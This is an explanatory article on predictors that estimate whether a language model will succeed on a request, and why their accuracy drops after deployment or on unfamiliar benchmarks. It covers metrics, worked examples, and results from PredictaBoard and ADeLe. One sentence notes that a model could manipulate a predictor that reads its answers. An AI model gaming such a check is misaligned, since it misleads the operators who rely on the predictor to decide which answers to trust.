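# Whether AI success predictors stay accurate after deployment

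## What a success predictor measures and what changes in use

A success predictor is a model or rule that estimates how likely an AI system, called the subject model, is to handle a particular request correctly. Today the subject model is usually a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and produces text. An operator can use the estimate to decide whether to let the subject model answer or to send the request to a person or a stronger, more expensive model.

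Developers normally fit a predictor on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking the answers, and then score it on benchmark questions they held back. The subject model's offline predictability is how well the predictor anticipates the model's results on those held-back questions. In deployment, other people write the requests, and often nobody marks the answers. How much accuracy the predictor keeps depends on what changes. Some changes do little harm even though they make the usual metrics look worse, and some very harmful ones leave the predictor's output looking the same as before.

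Evaluators usually average a system's test results, but an average doesn't show how the system will behave on a given new problem. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposed recording each success and failure on the test and training a second model on these records. The second model estimates the probability of a result from a description of the system and the problem. The paper called this model an assessor, a term many later papers keep, and suggested that every deployed AI system should come with one. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) distinguishes assessors for a single LLM from generic ones, which also take a description of the LLM as input. In that paper, the description is the LLM's record on a small set of reference questions, so a new LLM needs only a short test before the generic assessor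 can make predictions about it.

### What the predictor can look at

The input that takes the least compute is the text of the request, because the subject model doesn't have to run. A typical method turns the text into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together) and fits a logistic regression to predict success or failure from it. A predictor can also read the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes the request, but this requires a partial run and access that customers of a closed model do not have. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for pairs of LLM and predictor, allows both inputs but excludes the LLM's finished answer, partly because a model could manipulate a predictor that reads its answers.

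Another source is the model's confidence, which the operator can get by asking the model how sure it is or by reading probabilities from its output. If the subject model is an agent (an LLM that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system), the predictor can also use the steps completed so far to revise its estimate during the task.

Waiting for more information can improve the estimate, but it costs money. *Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, describes an experiment on data wrangling (putting messy records into a fixed format) with four sizes of the LLM GPT-3. For the largest, the model's own confidence had a mean squared error of 0.096 as a forecast of success. A small external predictor, which had only a description of the request and of the model, had a higher error of 0.125, but it could stop a request likely to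 fail before anyone paid for it. Rejecting every request with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3 is obsolete and data wrangling is a narrow task, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

### Why anyone would accept a less accurate model

Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night. The other is better on average, but its misses follow no pattern. A driver can know when to take over from the first system but not from the second. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) find that designers in aviation and nuclear engineering, who model the ways a system can fail, also prefer failures they expect to rarer ones they cannot foresee.

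Suppose two models each receive the same 1,000 requests, 800 easy and 200 hard. The predictable model succeeds on 95% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones, or 82% overall, and a predictor tells easy requests from hard ones perfectly. The other model succeeds on 88% of both kinds, and nobody can find a pattern in its failures.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, supply a way to compare them. A correct final decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $\beta$. A person who does the task instead of accepting the model's answer is right with probability $a$ and spends effort worth $\lambda$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, accepting it is at least as good when

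$$p-(1-p)\beta \;\ge\; a-(1-a)\beta-\lambda, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \;\ge\; a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $a=1$, the values used in the main experiments, the threshold is 0.75. The person therefore accepts every answer from the rival model and earns an average of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 per request. With the predictable model, the person accepts the easy answers (0.90 each) and does the hard tasks by hand (0.50 each), for an average of 0.82. The predictable model is better to work with despite being six points less accurate, and the rival would need 91% accuracy to match it.

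Bansal and colleagues trained two types of classifier on six datasets to maximise this payoff directly. Expected payoff, computed from the probabilities the classifier assigned, rose in ten of the twelve cases. But payoff counted from actual right and wrong decisions fell in nine, including every case with real data (lending, credit risk, recidivism and hospital mortality). A predictable model can be better to work with, but a good score on a probability-based measure does not guarantee that it is.

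Predictability is also not useful by itself, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* therefore scores each LLM and predictor together, by how many requests the predictor can accept at a given error rate. A simple model's failures are not necessarily easy to foresee either. Zhou and colleagues imagine a classifier that sends every customer complaint to the same department. Its output is always known, but predicting whether that output is right requires working out where the complaint belongs, which is the task the classifier was supposed to do.

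### Scoring the predictor

For request $i$ out of $n$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of success and $y_i$ is the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates: of the requests that get 80%, about 80% should succeed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the requests into $B$ bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and the success rate $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of requests $n_b$ in the bin:

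$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\bigr|.$$

In the example, the predictor gives 0.95 to easy requests and 0.30 to hard ones. Both figures match the actual success rates, so the ECE is 0. The ECE would also be 0 for a predictor that gave 0.82 to every request, although that predictor would be no help in deciding anything.

Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. With $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures,

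$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Bigr).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The example has 820 successes, 760 of them easy, and 180 failures, 140 of them hard. Pairing each success with each failure gives 147,600 pairs. In 106,400 of them the success was easy and the failure hard. Another 38,800 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (106,400 + 19,400) / 147,600, or about 0.85. It is below 1 even though the predictor separates easy from hard perfectly, because some easy requests fail and some hard ones succeed.

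The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The example scores 0.080, all of it due to randomness that no predictor limited to the easy/hard distinction could remove. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, about the same as the average Zhou and colleagues report for ordinary people forecasting an AI's successes in experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux. The scale of the Brier score depends on how often the subject model succeeds, which makes comparisons between models awkward.

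An operator who has to act needs a threshold. *Selective classification* is the technical name for answering only some requests, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) has the standard definitions. If the operator accepts every request with a predicted probability of at least $\tau$, coverage is the share of requests accepted and selective risk is the failure rate among them:

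$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[p_i\ge\tau],\qquad
\mathrm{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf 1[p_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[p_i\ge\tau]}.$$

At $\tau=0.9$, the example has 80% coverage and 5% selective risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure, one that has got past the filter. This is the number that matters to most operators, and neither AUROC nor ECE determines it.

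### Five things that deployment can change

Researchers call test cases in-distribution if they come from the same source as the predictor's training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from another. "Out-of-distribution" covers some very different situations. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the example. The predictor still gives 0.95 to easy-looking requests and 0.30 to hard-looking ones, and the acceptance threshold stays at 0.9. The sizes of the changes are invented.

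| What changes | Coverage | Selective risk | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (offline) | 80% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Mix: 400 easy requests and 600 hard | 40% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Relation: easy-looking requests succeed 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.188 | 0.120 |
| Standard: users reject one correct answer in ten | 80% | 14.5% | 0.74 | 0.146 | 0.082 |
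| Version: a new model succeeds on 90% of hard requests | 80% | 5% | 0.57 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Reaction: users reword 100 hard requests to look easy | 90% | 12% | 0.68 | 0.122 | 0.065 |

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of requests that leaves the chance of success on each kind the same. In the table, AUROC drops and the Brier score nearly doubles, although every predicted probability is still exactly right and accepted requests fail no more often than before. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves the general result for medical prediction. When a model predicts an effect from its causes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under any change in the distribution of the causes, but its discrimination usually changes. A success predictor also predicts an effect from its causes, because the outcome follows from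 the request. A lower AUROC on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has stopped working. The paper adds that if calibration and discrimination both stay the same in a new setting, the setting was too similar to the old one to be much of a test.

The change of mix still halves coverage, and a person using the predictable model now earns 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66 per request, less than the 0.76 from the rival (if the rival keeps its 88%). The predictable model is the better choice only when more than 65% of requests are easy. Someone who chose it based on the benchmark mix would have the wrong model for this traffic, even though the predictor made no mistakes.

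All of this assumes that the predictor's inputs capture everything that affects success. Suppose the 800 easy-looking requests are really 700 that the model always gets right and 100 with a hidden difficulty, which it gets right 60% of the time. The average is still 95%. If deployment brings 400 of each, the success rate on easy-looking requests falls to 80%, although the model is no worse at either kind. The mix has changed in a way that the predictor can't detect, so the result matches the table's third row, not its second.

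In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a classifier that sorts customer requests by intent. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the available categories, to 30%, only 75.3% of accepted decisions were correct, against a target of 90%. Reweighting the calibration data by the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. An operator must notice the change before making this correction. In *SHIFT-JEV*, a study of LLMs that choose among fixed options, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed changes in how often each option was correct. A test on the frequencies of the model's own choices caught 95–99% of those missed changes.

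Conditional shift means that the chance of success changes for requests that look the same to the predictor. In the table's third row, the operator sees 800 predictions of 0.95 and 200 of 0.30, as before, but failures among accepted requests have quadrupled. AUROC, the Brier score and ECE would all reveal the problem, but computing them requires knowing which requests succeeded. Priye and colleagues show formally that if the distribution of inputs has not changed, comparing old and new inputs provides no information for correcting the predictor. In their simulations of a mild conditional shift, recalibrating with fresh outcome labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. When the shift was twice as severe, the recalibrated system accepted nothing.

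Saeed and colleagues describe a natural case in which the model gave wrong answers with high confidence to knowledge questions that resembled the familiar data. They set thresholds to keep selective risk under 10%, with a statistical guarantee for known conditions, and then tested them under shifts the guarantee did not cover. Selective risk exceeded 10% in 3–5 of 27 tests when they used their learned risk score, and in 5–15 when they used the model's highest option probability.

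Sometimes the standard for marking answers changes while the requests and answers stay the same. Benchmarks need a rule that a computer can apply, such as an exact match with a reference answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that several such rules exist, all meant to approximate what a human judge would accept. Users may have further requirements, for instance that a correct answer also be short enough to use. If they reject one in ten of the answers that the benchmark would have passed, selective risk nearly triples. The Brier score is 0.146, almost the same as the 0.145 after the change of mix, even though that change did not affect selective risk. A new standard is also a conditional shift, but it is easier to correct than the others because the operator can re-mark the old answers and refit the predictor without collecting new requests.

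Operators can be forced to switch to a new version of the subject model. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some providers retire old versions when they release new ones, and that a predictor specific to one version then needs new test results. In the table, the new version is much better on hard requests. Accepted requests are no more likely to fail than before, but the predictor still rejects hard requests that would now meet the 0.9 threshold. Its ECE is 0.12, the same as in the row where accepted failures quadrupled, because ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

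The last change comes from using the predictor. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the term "performative" for predictions that prompt actions which alter the outcome. Its example is a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes a loop in which developers fit a model, deploy it, and find that the distribution has shifted in response. With a success predictor, users may cause the shift by learning to rephrase requests that the system refuses. If 100 of the 200 hard requests come to look easy to the predictor, coverage rises to 90%. That would look like an improvement on a dashboard, even though failures among accepted requests have risen from 5% to 12%. The common response to such shifts is to retrain often on new data, but the operator usually has no outcomes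 to train on for rejected requests.

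## Predictors that read the question text, moved to another benchmark

A predictor that reads only the text of a request learns which features of past requests, such as topic, format or length, went with success. On a new benchmark, those features may be missing or may relate to success differently. *100 instances is all you need* and *PredictaBoard* both report that such predictors lost much of their already modest accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The models whose success was being predicted date from 2024 or earlier and are long obsolete, so the reasons for the losses now matter more than the scores.

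### Predicting a new model from 100 results

In the 2024 paper, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared a specific predictor, fitted to one LLM's results on thousands of questions, with a generic one that needs only about 100 results from a new LLM. They trained the generic predictor on results from older LLMs that had answered every training question, and set aside about 100 of the questions as a reference set. Each training example combined a question's features with an older LLM's passes and fails on the reference set, and the predictor learned to predict from these whether that LLM got the question right.

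The question features were either an OpenAI embedding of the text or the embedding's similarity to each reference question, and the similarities performed better more often. Choosing the reference questions by clustering or other careful methods worked no better overall than choosing them at random.

Pacchiardi and colleagues used two collections in their tests. The first has 4,285 questions from HELM-Lite, a reduced version of the benchmark suite HELM, with results for 30 LLMs. The second, KindsOfReasoning, which they assembled themselves, has 37,529 questions from 22 datasets, with results for 14 OpenAI models. For testing, they deliberately kept LLMs unlike the ones the generic predictor learned from: four versions of GPT-4 in KindsOfReasoning, and eight models from Anthropic and Meta in HELM-Lite.

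The predictors were scored first on a random sample of held-back questions, then on seven out-of-distribution splits, each of which left a whole group of tasks out of the training data.

| Collection | Tasks kept for testing | Test questions | Did a simpler method beat the generic predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KindsOfReasoning | Arithmetic | 14,943 | No |
| KindsOfReasoning | Causal reasoning | 11,648 | Yes |
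| KindsOfReasoning | Logical, spatial, analogical and similar reasoning | 10,938 | Yes |
| KindsOfReasoning | World knowledge and common sense | 8,481 | No |
| HELM-Lite | Mathematics | 1,312 | Yes |
| HELM-Lite | Legal questions | 1,557 | No |
| HELM-Lite | Common sense, medicine and other subjects | 1,416 | Yes |

Each of the simpler methods in the last column uses only part of the generic predictor's information. One learns only from the new LLM's 100 reference results, and the other only from the pooled results of all the older LLMs. On the random sample, the generic predictor almost always matched or beat both, and the specific predictor was always a little better than the generic one. On the seven other splits, no method won consistently. The method with 100 results sometimes beat the specific predictor, which had thousands of results from the same LLM. Pacchiardi and colleagues think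 the specific predictor had overfitted by learning patterns in the training datasets that don't hold elsewhere.

AUROC generally fell on the unfamiliar tasks. It held up best on arithmetic in KindsOfReasoning and on the last HELM-Lite split, and was low for every method on causal reasoning, the mixed reasoning split and mathematics. Some values were below 0.4, where the axis in Pacchiardi and colleagues' plot starts, so the plot doesn't show them. One of these was the generic predictor's result on arithmetic with randomly chosen reference questions.

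An AUROC below 0.4 is worse than chance, so an operator would have done better to reverse the ranking. Bad luck would be an unlikely explanation if the nearly 15,000 arithmetic questions were independent, but they come from 20 subtasks. A predictor that mostly reacts to the subtask is in effect ranking only 20 items, so the result could still be chance. Cutting the training data to 3,000 questions made little difference on the other splits, but on arithmetic it changed the specific predictor's AUROC more, raising it for some LLMs and lowering it for others. The relatively good results on arithmetic therefore look fragile.

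*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* examines methods that estimate a new LLM's total score on a benchmark from its results on a small sample of the questions. Even though the questions were familiar, all the methods depended on the new LLM resembling those in the training data. When it was stronger than those LLMs, few methods beat a plain average of the sampled results. The generic predictor faced the same problem on KindsOfReasoning, where it learned from GPT-3.5 and older models and then had to predict GPT-4's success. It still came close to the specific predictor on the random sample, perhaps because AUROC measures only ranking. A predictor that underestimates GPT-4 by the same amount on every question can still rank the questions correctly, but a fixed acceptance threshold would reject too many of them.

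### The accuracy-rejection curve and the predictably valid region

Pacchiardi and colleagues base *PredictaBoard*'s joint score for an LLM and its predictor on the accuracy-rejection curve, which one draws as follows:

1. Sort the test questions by predicted chance of success.
2. Reject questions one at a time, starting with the lowest prediction.
3. After each rejection, work out the LLM's accuracy on the questions that remain, and plot it against the share rejected.

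The curve starts at the LLM's overall accuracy and ends, by convention, at 100% when everything is rejected. It climbs early if the predictor is good, but stays roughly flat almost to the end if the predictor is no better than chance.

The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions an operator can accept while the accepted answers still reach a required accuracy, such as 0.9. It can be read from this curve at the smallest amount of rejection that reaches that accuracy. For a required accuracy of 0.9, it is the coverage at a selective risk of 10%. The predicted probability that the operator has to use as a cutoff may be quite different from 0.9.

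The model in the earlier example succeeds on 95% of 800 easy requests and 30% of 200 hard ones, or 82% overall. At a required accuracy of 0.8, the region covers all requests, so the operator needs no predictor. At 0.9, the operator has to reject the hard requests, and the region shrinks to 80%. At 0.96, the region is empty because even the easy requests fail too often. The rival model, which succeeds on 88% of both easy and hard requests, has a region of 100% at 0.8 and 0% at 0.9.

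The region depends on the LLM's accuracy as well as on the predictor, so any LLM that got 96% of a benchmark right would have a region of 100% at 0.95, however bad its predictor. The region on a new benchmark is also a best case, because finding the right cut-off requires the outcomes on that benchmark. An operator without those outcomes would have to reuse the old cut-off, which might accept too many failures or reject good answers unnecessarily.

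### From exam questions to BIG-Bench Hard

*PredictaBoard* covers 41 LLMs, from a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia to GPT-4o. Pacchiardi and colleagues turned the question text into numbers in four ways: OpenAI's embeddings, simple word frequencies, and two older methods that build a representation from individual words or word fragments (Word2Vec and FastText). They used each with three classifiers: two forms of logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. This gave 492 pairs of LLM and predictor (41 × 4 × 3). They trained every predictor on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options. They then tested it on the rest and, without refitting, on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks on which earlier LLMs did poorly.

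The predictors were weak even on MMLU-Pro, before they were moved to BBH. Most were only slightly better or worse than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The best rescaled Brier score was about 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the LLM's average accuracy. On BBH, the AUROCs ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.60, and calibration worsened even more.

The largest predictably valid regions were these:

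| Required accuracy | MMLU-Pro (familiar) | BBH (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84.8% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 49.5% (calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b) |
| 0.9 | 22.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 4.0% (calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b) |
| 0.95 | 5.1% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 0% |

The 84.8% is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o already got about 75% of MMLU-Pro right, so the predictor had to raise accuracy by only five points. It did so by rejecting 15% of the questions, about half of which GPT-4o would have answered correctly. Reaching 0.9 requires a real ability to predict failures, and at that level an operator could keep fewer than a quarter of the questions even on the familiar benchmark.

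The table also doesn't measure how much any one pair lost. Pacchiardi and colleagues had no BBH results for the GPT-4o models, so pairs that used those models could not appear in the second column. Six of the nine pairs that ranked in the top five on MMLU-Pro at one or more of the required accuracies used GPT-4o. The best pairs on one benchmark therefore differ from the best on the other partly because of missing data.

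The other three pairs, which used open models, allow a fairer comparison. At a required accuracy of 0.9, their regions on MMLU-Pro were 6.1%, 5.1% and 3.0%. None of them were in the top five on BBH, where the fifth-largest region was 1.0%, so each must have shrunk to 1.0% or less. Some decline is normal when the top performers on one test are checked on another, but these regions were already small and almost nothing was left of them. Someone choosing a model by its rank on MMLU-Pro would have had little reason to expect the same order on BBH.

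The ranking of text representations changed too. All nine leading pairs on MMLU-Pro used OpenAI's embeddings, the richest of the four representations. At 0.9 on BBH, four of the top five pairs used FastText and one used Word2Vec. Pacchiardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2024 study, where OpenAI's embeddings were generally best on familiar questions but often worse than simpler methods on unfamiliar ones.

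These rankings are fragile, however. For calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b with one form of logistic regression, the region on BBH at a required accuracy of 0.8 was 49.5% with FastText and 2.0% with Word2Vec. The areas under the two accuracy-rejection curves were much closer, at 0.786 and 0.753. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in its height can greatly change where it crosses the required accuracy, so it is hard to judge a predictor from a single region size without also looking at the curve.

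### Why so little carried over

These predictors probably lose accuracy on another benchmark partly because they rely on the topic of the question. A predictor can easily learn from embeddings that a model does worse on law, for example. *PredictaBoard* lists the five questions that GPT-4o got right despite the lowest predicted probabilities of success, between 0.35 and 0.39, and all five are long legal problems. What the predictor learned about law exams was of little use on the puzzles in BBH.

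Pooling many datasets can make such cues look more useful than they are. Suppose half the test questions come from a dataset on which the LLM succeeds 90% of the time, and half from one on which it succeeds 50% of the time. A predictor that only recognises which dataset a question belongs to has an AUROC of 0.74. On a single new dataset, its AUROC falls to 0.5 because it cannot tell easy questions from hard ones within a dataset. The random sample from KindsOfReasoning mixed 22 datasets, so part of the AUROC there may have come from recognising the source dataset.

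A question's topic can be a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly, even in a familiar subject. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), LLMs estimated the probability of outcomes without any training examples for the task. Their performance varied widely between tasks built from the same dataset, and expertise in the subject did not explain the differences. Those tasks are very different from exam questions, but the results suggest that a predictor may gain little from learning that a model is good at medicine.

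A second possibility is that the predictors saw too little variety in training. *PredictaBoard* trained them on one benchmark, and Pacchiardi and colleagues list the small number of datasets among its limitations. More questions of the same sort probably wouldn't help, since shrinking the training set to 3,000 changed little in the 2024 study. More datasets might help, but the 2024 predictors had already learned from several and still did badly on most of the unfamiliar tasks. In that study, the researchers also chose each predictor's settings by its performance on questions from the training datasets, which favours predictors that fit those datasets too closely. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest fixing this by choosing the settings on data from another source, though they did not try it.

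They also suggest that LLM failures may be partly random, which would limit every predictor. Variation between runs can't explain much of this, because they ran the LLMs at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words. But a failure may recur on every run and still be impossible to predict from the question.

Some of the apparent randomness comes from the benchmark. *PredictaBoard* also lists the five GPT-4o failures with the highest predicted chance of success, between 0.94 and 0.97. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these failures to GPT-4o because the predictions seem reasonable. But at least three of the five questions have more than one right option. One asks for an expression equal to 3 × (4 × 7), and four of the ten options equal 84. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and lists the correct answer twice, with different spellings.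 A third asks which statement about meiosis is false, but two of the statements are false. No predictor could determine from the question which right answer the benchmark would accept. Such errors make a predictor look worse offline than it is, and they need not occur in deployment.

Randomness can't be the full explanation, because some predictors do stay accurate on another benchmark. *Beyond Scores* (2026) reports results for 41 LLMs on three sets of mathematics questions. A predictor estimated each LLM's abilities from one set and used them to predict which questions it would answer correctly in another. Mean AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, higher than the best pair in *PredictaBoard* achieved within a single benchmark. But the sets of mathematics questions are much more alike than exams and BBH are, and this predictor also used estimates of separate abilities, so the comparison doesn't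 show how much of the improvement is due to the method and how much to the easier test.

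## Predictors built on what a task demands

A predictor can use a description of what a question demands of anyone who tries to answer it, such as medical knowledge or careful logic, instead of learning from the question's wording. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with a high jumper in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of past attempts doesn't help much in predicting the next one unless we also know how high the bars were. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three.

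Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built success predictors on what a task demands. Their method is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their predictors lost less accuracy than predictors based on the task's text, but they still lost a good deal.

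### Rating one question

ADeLe rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the applied, natural, formal and social sciences, and of everyday facts. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need).

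Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three example questions for each level. Level 0 means the question does not need the ability. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question one level higher. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to estimate levels from human success rates instead.

Another scale, unguessability, is the chance of getting a question wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* explains that a program can compute this from the number of options, so the scale needs no rubric.

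GPT-4o does the rating. It gets a separate prompt for each scale, containing the rubric and the question, and has to reason step by step before giving a whole number. For a medical question about a 58-year-old man, it gave these ratings:

| Rating | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied science (which includes medicine) |
| 4 | Natural science |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
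| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does not know |
| 0 | Abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social science |

A random forest then turns the ratings into a probability of success. Its many decision trees each use thresholds, such as whether the natural-science rating is at least 4, to sort a question into a group of similar past questions. A tree's estimate is the share of that group the LLM got right, and the forest averages these estimates. Each LLM has its own forest, fitted only to its own results.

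Nobody could work through a whole forest by hand, but Zhou and colleagues also give a simple formula in the *Nature* supplement. It uses the LLM's ability on each scale, which is the demand level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. With ability $a_i$ and rating $d_i$ on scale $i$, and a chance $g$ of guessing correctly, the score is

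$$S=\left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^{r}+g^{\,r}\right)\right]^{1/r},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

An $r$ of 0.25 ranked successes and failures best among the reported values. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes it has 4.3 on every scale. On the medical question, $\sigma$ would then be 0.33 for applied science, 0.57 for natural science and 0.99 for each scale rated 0. The score would be 0.68 if nobody could guess the answer, and 0.78 if the question had ten options.

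These scores work better as a ranking than as probabilities. The formula cannot give even an LLM with unlimited ability a score above 0.81 on an unguessable question, because it lowers the score when a lucky guess is impossible. The forest avoids this problem because it learns from results how often questions with similar ratings ended in success.

### The three tests

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They tested 15 LLMs on them, all now obsolete: six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

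They compared the demand-based predictor with two that use the question's text. One is a random forest that takes the average of the question's word embeddings as input. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small LLM that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the full question.

Each predictor faced three tests. In the random split, its training data included other questions from the same tasks. In the second test they withheld whole tasks, such as the law questions in MMLU-Pro, and in the third they withheld whole benchmarks. These are the average results:

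| Predictor | AUROC: random split | AUROC: new tasks | AUROC: new benchmarks | ECE: random split | ECE: new tasks | ECE: new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |

The averages weight each LLM by its accuracy, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002. The *Nature* supplement gives nearly the same figures for the demand ratings: AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, with ECEs of 0.024 on new tasks and 0.038 on new benchmarks. Two of its captions appear to swap the labels "task" and "benchmark", but its other tables match the order above.

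On the random split, the demand-based predictor had no advantage in ranking over the fine-tuned Llama, but on new benchmarks it did. There it kept 73% of its margin above chance (0.5), while the fine-tuned Llama kept 56% and the word embeddings kept none. The comparison with Llama is more informative, because averaged word embeddings ignore word order and represent questions poorly.

The low calibration errors are encouraging, but they may understate the errors on individual benchmarks. Suppose a predictor gives 0.7 to every question in two new benchmarks of equal size, and the LLM gets 90% of one right and 50% of the other. The predictor is off by 20 points on each, but the errors cancel in an ECE calculated on both together. The supplement's calibration plots for the random split pool all 16,108 predictions for an LLM in one set of bins. If the ECEs for new benchmarks also come from pooled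 predictions, an operator with a single new kind of work could see an error much larger than 0.037.

Publicity for the method has overstated its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives "~88% accuracy" in predicting performance on new tasks, for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure matches the two models' AUROCs on the random split, 0.88 and 0.87. But an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right, and the random split does not contain new tasks. On new benchmarks, both models' AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.83.

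### How an AUROC can fall below 0.5

The word embeddings' weighted average AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.480, slightly worse than random guessing. This is partly due to the weighting, since the unweighted average over the 15 LLMs is 0.52. But for several of the more accurate LLMs, the AUROC was around 0.4, too far below 0.5 to be explained by rounding.

A predictor can do worse than chance if the relationship between a cue and success reverses in a new benchmark. Suppose that in the training benchmarks, chemical names mostly appear in requests to design molecules, which the LLM usually gets wrong. The predictor learns to expect failure when it sees chemical names. If the new benchmark contains easy chemistry questions and hard law questions, the predictor will rate the LLM as less likely to succeed on the chemistry questions than on the law questions.

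Withholding one benchmark at a time can also push the AUROC below 0.5, even when no cue has changed its meaning. For example, an LLM might succeed on 90% of an easy benchmark and 50% of a hard one of equal size, while the predictor can learn only the average success rate of its training data. The predictor gives every easy question 0.5 after training on the hard benchmark, and every hard question 0.9 after training on the easy one. The pooled predictions have an AUROC of 0.26. The same two benchmarks gave an AUROC of 0.74 in the earlier example, where the predictor could recognise the source of each question.

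With 20 benchmarks, withholding one usually changes the training average much less. But AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a small shift can matter if the predictor has little other information. MMLU-Pro supplies 34% of the questions, so withholding it could change the average considerably. Calculating AUROC within each withheld benchmark and then averaging the results would remove this effect. It would also better show whether the predictor can distinguish easy requests from hard ones within a new kind of work, which is what an operator needs to know.

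On new benchmarks, the word embeddings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.114, slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama's 0.121, so ECE alone would not have shown how badly the embeddings ranked questions.

### Does thin coverage explain the loss?

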